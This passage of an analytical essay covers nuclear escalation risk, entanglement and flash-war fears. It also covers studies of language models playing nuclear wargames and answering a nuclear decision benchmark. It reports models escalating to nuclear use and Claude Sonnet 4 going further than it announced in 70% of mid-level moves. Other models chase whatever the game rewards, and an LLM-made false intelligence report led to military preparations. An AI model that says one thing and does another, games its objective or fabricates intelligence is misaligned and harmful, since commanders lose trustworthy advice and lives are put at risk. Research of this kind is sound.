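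Both ideas can be partly true if the risk grows with the size of the war. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state should accept a risk of up to 1%. If a raid carries a 0.2% risk and an invasion carries 5%, the state may raid its neighbour but shouldn't invade. But this reasoning can explain almost any outcome afterwards, because one can always say that leaders thought the risk was low enough if they went to war and too high if they didn't. A proper test would need risk estimates that leaders made beforehand.

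India and Pakistan fought the Kargil War in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Hundreds died on each side as India fought to retake ground that Pakistan had seized. But India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir, even though attacking Pakistan's supply routes across it would have made the ground easier to retake. Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

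The paradox fits Pakistan's decision to attack, though the two countries had also fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either had nuclear weapons. It fits India's restraint less well. A government that saw no risk of nuclear war would have had less reason to stay on its side of the line, although India also wanted international support. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur concluded that the danger of nuclear war itself had encouraged Pakistan, which expected it to restrain India and bring in outside powers.

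*Emerging Technologies* suggests that the paradox may apply to both sides of the war in Ukraine. Russia has fought a large conventional war, and Western governments have sent Ukraine advanced weapons, but neither has wanted to escalate to nuclear use. The political scientist Janice Stein describes how Washington tested how much it could send without provoking Russia. But in autumn 2022 Washington was seriously concerned that Russia might use a nuclear weapon, which shows that it didn't regard the nuclear level as stable. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia didn't need a stable nuclear balance with it to feel safe invading. The relevant nuclear balance is between Russia and NATO, which have avoided fighting each other directly.

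The risk that a war turns nuclear depends on its length as well as its size. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models how conventional forces affect the balance of power and how long a war lasts, and therefore the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. Schram finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces once this danger is taken into account. If the risk of a nuclear exchange were 1% a week, it would be about 4% over a four-week war and about 41% over a year-long war.

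### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* explains how a conventional war could become nuclear without anyone planning it:

1. Militaries attack whatever threatens them, including radars, submarines and command posts.
2. Some of these targets also protect, control or carry nuclear weapons.
3. The victim's nuclear forces therefore grow weaker or more exposed as the war goes on.
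4. Its leaders, who have poor information, may think a disarming attack has begun.
5. They may then use nuclear weapons, or give officers authority to use them, while they still can.

Posen worried particularly about the seas north of Norway, where NATO crews hunting Soviet attack submarines could have sunk missile submarines by mistake. In the 1980s the US Navy also planned to sink missile submarines on purpose, to shift the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

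One objection is that such losses build up slowly. Suppose a state has 12 missile submarines, thinks it needs six, and loses 10% of those remaining each week. It would take seven weeks to fall below six, which leaves time to issue warnings or negotiate. If better sensors and faster targeting doubled the weekly loss rate, it would take four weeks.

In 2018 James Acton made a similar argument about entanglement, the use of the same equipment for both nuclear and conventional purposes. American early-warning satellites also watch for conventional attacks, so an enemy fighting a conventional war would have good reason to blind them. Washington could misread this just as it could misread a cyberattack on them. Weapons can be entangled too. SIPRI cites Russia's Iskander system, which fires short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

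Leaders who lose a radar that serves both nuclear and conventional forces could allow for the possibility that the enemy attacked it for conventional reasons. Suppose they put the chance of a coming nuclear strike at 1%, and an enemy preparing one would attack the radar 90% of the time. An enemy with no nuclear plans might still attack it 30% of the time because it supports conventional defences, so losing it should raise their estimate only to about 3%. If the radar served only nuclear forces, an enemy with no nuclear plans might hit it by mistake 1% of the time, and losing it should raise the estimate to about 48%. This dual use, known as entanglement, therefore makes an attack on the radar more likely but weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike.

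Acton's argument also rests on a second risk, that once the radar is gone, its owner has nothing to check the next satellite warning against. In the earlier crisis example, a state without its second sensor would put the chance that an alarm is real at 91%, even in cases where that sensor would have lowered it to 9%.

The war in Ukraine has partially tested whether attacks on a nuclear power's strategic forces lead to nuclear use. Ukraine has struck one of Russia's strategic early-warning radars and its bomber bases, and Russia hasn't responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine couldn't follow up with a nuclear attack, so Russia had much less to fear than if the United States had destroyed the radar. SIPRI notes that Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including those by drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use.

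### What AI adds to a conventional war

AI lets a military choose and attack far more targets, and its planners may not know which of them have a nuclear role. Suppose they approve 100 targets a day, 2% of those targets also serve nuclear forces, and a check catches 95% of these. The check then misses about one every ten days. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day and the check stays the same, it misses about one a day. If software also improves the check so that it catches 99.5%, the rate returns to one every ten days. Better checking therefore deserves as much attention as faster targeting. People also misidentify targets without AI, as when the United States mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

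Software might also choose a weapon that is efficient but alarms the other side. Stephen Herzog, a nuclear specialist, gave Keating the example of a conventionally armed American missile that fails when launched at China from far away. An AI system might reassign its target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China would then have seconds instead of minutes to work out whether it was under nuclear attack.

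Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026 American forces prepared to act on a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*.

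Biddle thinks the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have taken many further steps, because China could have responded to the seizure of a ship in many ways that didn't involve nuclear weapons. But the case supports SIPRI's view that AI can affect nuclear risk from outside the nuclear system, since a false report led to military preparations even though people supervised the work.

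SIPRI focuses on software that advises commanders and on autonomy in conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces. It thinks the danger depends partly on how a state keeps its weapons. The United States and Russia can launch within minutes, whereas China and India usually store warheads apart from launchers, which leaves more time to discover a mistake. Smaller arsenals, such as North Korea's and Pakistan's, may become more vulnerable to improved conventional weapons. SIPRI doesn't settle whether AI creates new risks or mainly worsens old ones. An earlier RAND study for the US Air Force found that a single technology is rarely the main reason deterrence fails, and that combinations of technologies are more dangerous.

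### The "flash crash" analogy

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Trading programs had been reacting to one another faster than people could follow. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses the episode to illustrate the fear of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons react to one another in the same way.

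Suppose one fleet fires a missile at another, and each fleet's systems then answer every attack with 1.2 times as many missiles as they received. If each exchange takes ten seconds, the two fleets will have fired a total of 100 missiles by the seventeenth exchange, less than three minutes later. If each side answered with 0.8 times as many, they would fire about five in total.

The analogy understates the danger in one respect, because markets have safeguards that a war lacks. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move too far. During the crash, a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can pause two hostile navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship. Each side could limit its own systems, for example by requiring a person's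 approval after the first reply, but it might fear that the enemy had set no such limit.

The analogy also exaggerates in another respect. Warships take hours or days to move into range, and a destroyer that has fired all its missiles can't easily reload at sea. If the two fleets in the example had 100 missiles between them, the exchange would end once those were fired, and people would have to decide what to do next. They would have to account for dead crews and face angry publics, but they would still have time to talk before anyone used nuclear weapons. The analogy is closer for cyberattacks and electronic jamming, which don't run out of ammunition in the same way.

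Scharre said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that there were no good answers to how leaders would control escalation or stop a war fought at superhuman speed. Horowitz objects that arguments about machine-speed escalation generally rest on strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty affects behaviour. Commanders who don't know what their autonomous weapons will do might keep them under tighter control.

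### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an early wargame on this subject. Players varied how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. The game was exploratory and was played before militaries had today's AI, so it is better evidence of how people might use autonomy than of how current systems would behave.

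The Hoover Institution has run a more recent series of games about Taiwan. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, describes how players from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension grew between the United States and China. In the version described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), players advise the US president while an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats.

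In a 2025 exercise, Keating played one of China's top military leaders. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all the ships in the area. The system had been 95% accurate in tests, and at that rate it would have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent decisions. Keating's group switched it on but required a person to approve each shot. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, and the crisis grew much worse.

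The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail. The players' caution is more informative. Every group in that session kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This doesn't fit well with the fear that commanders will hand over control to automated systems as soon as they feel pressed for time, though the players were in a Washington conference room and had no real ships at risk.

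Caution can also invite attack. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and one of AI. The team backed down against the human council, which seemed ready to act aggressively. It attacked the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu, in preparation for an invasion, when the AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation. The China team consisted of Americans, and other differences between the two games could explain the result. But the games show why less aggressive military AI wouldn't automatically be safer.

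CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is less dramatic than much of the writing on flash wars. It suggests that the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change how risky escalation looks to leaders, but could change which targets they attack. The main danger would then be a strike that blinds the opponent, which is close to Acton's concern.

### Stopping short with conventional weapons

AI and precise conventional weapons could also help leaders keep a war limited. *Emerging Technologies* points out that accurate long-range missiles let a state respond strongly without using nuclear weapons, and that satellites can give leaders more time to understand a crisis. Ukraine has used drones and missiles to damage Russia's Black Sea fleet and oil industry without provoking a nuclear response. A president with good conventional options might never need to consider a limited nuclear strike.

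A conventional response works only if the opponent sees it as strong. In the Livermore game, the United States answered Russia's nuclear attack with conventional weapons alone, which encouraged the adversaries in Asia to take more risks. The response can also be too effective. Acton told Keating that if AI helped the United States win quickly over Taiwan, this would put "pressure on the Chinese to use nuclear weapons right away". Although a short war leaves less time for accidents, the losing side also has less time to accept defeat.

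Whether a war stays limited may depend more on the choice of targets than on the speed of the campaign. The United States is developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Drones that sink landing ships in the strait would defeat the invasion without hitting anything China needs to deter a nuclear attack. Missile strikes on radars and command posts in mainland China might win the war sooner, but they would give Chinese leaders much more reason to fear for their nuclear forces.

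## What history and simulations can and cannot show

Nobody knows whether Chinese leaders would answer such strikes with nuclear weapons, because no leader has had to make that decision. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when no other state had nuclear weapons. Since the first Soviet test in 1949, no state has used them in war, and nuclear powers have rarely fought each other. Researchers have only a few cases to study, such as the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969, the Kargil War and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. They can't rerun any of these conflicts without nuclear weapons to see what would have changed.

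### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The record does limit how high the risk can have been. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war between nuclear states was the same, *p*, in every year from 1949 to 2026. The chance of getting through all 77 years is then (1 − *p*)^77, which falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 3.8%.

At 95% confidence, the annual risk could have been anything from zero to about 3.8%. That range allows for very different futures:

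| Constant annual risk | Chance of no war in 77 years | Chance of war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% | 39% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 86% |

Someone who thought in 1949 that the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should by now be only about 67% sure that it is 0.1%. It would take 299 years without a nuclear war to rule out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence.

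The calculation assumes that the risk never changed, but it was probably much higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. If almost all the risk fell in ten severe crises, the record is compatible with a 26% chance of war in each of them. The calculation also treats each year as independent, although leaders who have just lived through a bad crisis may handle the next one differently. Very few of the 77 years involved modern AI.

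The people doing this calculation are also survivors, so their sample is biased. Out of 1,000 possible histories with an annual risk of 3.8%, about 50 would reach 2026 without a nuclear war. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, researchers exist only in those 50 histories, and all of them find no nuclear war in their past, just as they would if the risk were tiny. If a war would instead have left a tenth as many researchers, about a third of the researchers across all 1,000 histories would find no war in their past, compared with the 5% of histories that had none. Under that assumption, counting researchers rather than histories raises the upper limit on the annual risk from 3.8% to about 6.6%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to count. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the nuclear taboo, since anyone who studies it can observe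 only crises that ended without nuclear use.

Another approach is to estimate the risk piece by piece. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* divides the total into 14 scenarios, which differ, for example, in whether a crisis or a conventional war comes before the nuclear attack. This helps to show which parts of the estimate have evidence behind them. Around 1980, nearly three alarms a year led American officers to hold a threat assessment conference. These alarms alone would add almost 0.3% to the annual risk if one in 1,000 led to war, but only about 0.003% if one in 100,000 did, and no data can show which figure is closer.

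### Have nuclear weapons kept the peace?

In 2009 the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states over more than a century. He found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war with each other but more likely to have smaller military disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. War was more likely when only one of the two had nuclear weapons.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this in 2015, pointing out that the earlier work implied that two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference between such pairs and others in either wars or smaller disputes. Pairs with only one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict but not more wars.

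An effect as large as 2.7 million should raise suspicion. If a group contains no wars, a standard statistical model fits the data better and better as the estimated effect grows, so the estimate grows without limit. But a group could have no wars by chance. If an ordinary pair of states fights one war every 1,000 years on average, and nuclear-armed pairs have a combined 300 years of history, there would be a 74% chance of finding no wars even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The count also depends on whether Kargil is classified as a war. Researchers usually call a conflict a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die, and Kargil is close to that threshold.

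The comparison with ordinary pairs of states may not be fair, because states tend to build nuclear weapons when they have dangerous enemies. If Washington and Moscow would have fought a war every 50 years on average without nuclear weapons, they would still have had a 21% chance of avoiding one for 77 years by luck. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have kept the superpowers from fighting another even without nuclear weapons.

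Bell and Miller seem right that the statistics don't show a nuclear peace. But failing to find an effect in so little data is not good evidence that there is none.

### Reading near misses both ways

Even people who took part in the same crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later wrote that the risk of nuclear escalation may have been as large as one in 100. War and nuclear escalation aren't quite the same event, but that difference hardly explains a gap of more than thirtyfold.

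False alarms invite the same disagreement. Pessimists emphasise how often something went seriously wrong, while optimists note that somebody caught the mistake every time. Suppose one false alarm in ten would lead to war with a fragile warning system, but only one in 1,000 with a robust one. The chance of getting through 20 false alarms without a war would be 12% with the fragile system and 98% with the robust one. Twenty harmless alarms therefore favour the robust system by about eight to one.

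No false alarm has led to nuclear war, which seems to support the optimists, but the alarms may not have been equally severe tests. If most of them happened in calm years, even a fragile system would usually have avoided war. Militaries also repair the faults they discover, so judging by old alarms may overstate today's risk, but new equipment brings undiscovered faults. The public list of incidents is also unreliable, because governments have reason to hide them and writers have reason to dramatize them.

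### Language models as players

Researchers can use simulations to study crises that have not happened. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. The models chose each country's actions from a list of 27. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT-4-Base escalated more than the others. It was also the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers.

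The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they used are long out of date.

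Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a more elaborate tournament, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and chose one, which could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

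| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | None | 7% | 14%, both by accident |

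(The wins leave out games between two copies of the same model.)

The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced, but in the range from a nuclear demonstration to a limited strike, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of earlier turns but did not adapt to it.

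No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Threats didn't work well. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of the 285 explicit conditional threats. After moves at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, they de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main text, or 14% according to an appendix.

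Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The published totals don't quite establish this, because they group opponents who escalated with those who stayed at the same level. Knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened would also help. If they did so only 10% of the time, threats would still have had an effect, even though they "failed" in 73% of cases.

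### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was. A large enough lead won the game immediately, and in games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won. A model that made a concession would lose territory unless its opponent conceded more. The models didn't see the numerical value of each action, but they could see the results after every turn.

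Another rule sharply reduced the value of threatening the enemy's cities unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. Payne included it to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting, but it also meant that these threats gained more territory after the first nuclear use.

The scenarios also discouraged conceding. In one, failing to act first meant "certain destruction", and in another, "all options must be considered" to avoid national annihilation. Payne suggests that the models' refusal to concede may come from their training or from an exaggerated concern for reputation. A simpler explanation is that they had little reason to concede in the game.

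The rules don't fully explain the outcomes, because different models played the same game differently. In games without a deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and their game ended on the seventh. However, these two games had different scenarios.

The effect of deadlines is the tournament's most striking result, but it comes from very few games. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% without deadlines to 33% with them, while GPT-5.2's rose from 0% to 75%. If deadlines made no difference, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time for each model. The two results are also not independent, because the models played each other in six of the games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which might explain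 part of the change. Two of the four deadline scenarios involved a threat to the nation's survival.

The most widely quoted figure, that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, partly reflects the length of the games. They averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides, so a 9% chance of nuclear use on each move would produce it in about 95% of games. The figure also counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, including threats against cities, so it may overstate actual use.

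A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how the tournament simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more aggressive. Accidents never made a move milder, and the published totals for each model include them. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Payne acknowledges this in his text, but his table counts both wars in GPT-5.2's results.

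### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent or a score. It asked them what a particular state should do in each of 151 scenarios. Half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. The researchers varied the state and the wording to create 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

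In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, recommended a nuclear threat or attack least often (8% of the time), and GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so most often (23%). Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended a nuclear attack more than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

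All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model can be fairly consistent and still score this low, because one that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. More seriously, on 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

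The models' choices varied widely with the state they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and just under 10% for the United States. GLM's rate was 55% for North Korea and 13% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the differences don't necessarily reflect bias, since Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

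Adding sentences describing an existential threat and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. They significantly increased the rate for only three of the eight models, by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A similar version mentioning a tactical strike significantly affected only DeepSeek.

A model's behaviour in a crisis didn't predict its advice on other nuclear questions. GLM and Gemini rejected cooperation in about 70% of their arms-control responses, yet every model almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to build them. The fixed options also left out answers the models would have chosen. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control prompts, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

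### Strategy, recitation or rewards

A model may escalate for at least three reasons: it has worked out that escalation suits the situation, it is repeating what strategists have written, or it is pursuing whatever the game rewards.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, emphasise the writing that models learn from, which is full of threats and resolve but contains much less about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach public texts.

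Some evidence fits this explanation. In the benchmark's "None of the above" test, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can also matter. Nine models advised a nuclear power facing an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching always led to victory. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese.

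In a second test, Touchent gave the same model an English prompt in which its side was already winning. It launched 93% of the time when instructed to reason in English and 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese. The prompts contained no moral language, but the Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost or millions of deaths. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki may explain this, though he could not inspect the models' training data. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language.

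League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the game leads AI players to escalate. They had AI players run two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the conflict escalated to nuclear use. They did only a few runs of each version. Their players could also write their own moves, while those in Payne's tournament chose from a list, so League and Dawson can't say which difference between the two games affected the outcome.

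GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its results support League and Dawson's suspicion:

| Study | What counted as success | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Launching always won | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Payne, with a deadline | Holding more territory at the end | Reached the level of nuclear use in 8 of 8 games |
| Payne, without a deadline | Gaining a decisive lead, with 40 turns to do it | Reached that level in 1 of 6 games |
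| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing | Recommended nuclear use in under 0.01% of escalation responses, and a nuclear threat in 15% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and the benchmark's scenarios are often less desperate. But the same model went from almost never recommending nuclear use to almost always launching, and the most plausible reason seems to be that success was defined differently.

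Both rewards and recitation of the past can influence how a player behaves. League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A player that recites the past like this would be least useful in an unprecedented crisis, the kind simulations are supposed to explore.

The evidence that models reason about strategy is more mixed. In Payne's tournament, models often predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, and some of their written assessments were perceptive. But accurate predictions in a game with clear rules don't show that a model understands how a frightened government would behave. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices resembled the humans' at first and then diverged. The models explained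 their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, which is very different from what Payne found.

### Whether human wargames do better

Panda and Reddie argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models provide data about language models instead. A human player brings professional experience and habits that may never come up in an interview, and can discuss the reasons for a decision afterwards. This is a strong reason to prefer human players, since people will probably make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis.

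But human games share several of the same weaknesses. Players know that nobody will die. They also respond to the objectives they receive, and may have read the same books on strategy that went into the models' training data. League and Dawson add that games bias players towards action, since most people come to a wargame wanting to do something. A team that must recommend a response by three o'clock will probably recommend some action, though a real cabinet might wait. The specialists in the earlier games about hacking and Taiwan had relevant experience, but none had experience of fighting a nuclear war.

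Human games are also hard to repeat. If four out of 20 teams use nuclear weapons, the 95% confidence interval for the rate among similar teams runs from about 6% to 44%. A researcher could run a language model 1,000 times and measure its rate to within about three percentage points, but that only measures one model more precisely. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak 100 times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, since repeating a biased measurement does not remove the bias.

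Comparing models with human players can show whether the two behave alike, but not whether either behaves as leaders would in a nuclear crisis. Historical crises are an imperfect test because a model may reproduce the outcome from its training data. For now, games with human players seem much more useful for finding out what worries experienced people and where their plans fail than for estimating how likely a war is.

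### Evidence about deterrence, evidence about AI advice

The games between language models are weak evidence about deterrence between states. Payne's finding that threats rarely work resembles what Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in the historical record. But it doesn't independently confirm their result if the models learned from the same history and the scholarship about it. The finding that willingness to escalate mattered more than nuclear superiority follows largely from a rule that gave territory to the more aggressive side.

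Such games can still help researchers develop a theory, for instance by showing that its assumptions have unexpected consequences. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to study ideas from international relations without claiming that they behave like human leaders or states. A result from such a study would be a reason to look for the same pattern among people.

The games are better evidence about the risks of AI advice, because those risks depend on how the models themselves behave. If a staff officer asks a model for options, it makes little difference whether a nuclear threat comes from reasoning, recitation or a badly chosen objective. The officer needs to know that the advice can change with the deadline, the stated goal or the language, or when the same question is asked again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time on a certain question,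 an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33% chance.

None of these experiments measured what people did with the advice. A commander might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or give it too much weight after the software had been right several times, as some participants did in the North Korea experiment on automation bias. Militaries would also add their own instructions, documents and safeguards, which could make a model behave quite differently.

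The models also change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since Payne's tournament, and results for an older version may not carry over. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use in 86% of its tournament games, while Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of Touchent's English-language runs when its side was losing. Because each version took a different test, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the test.
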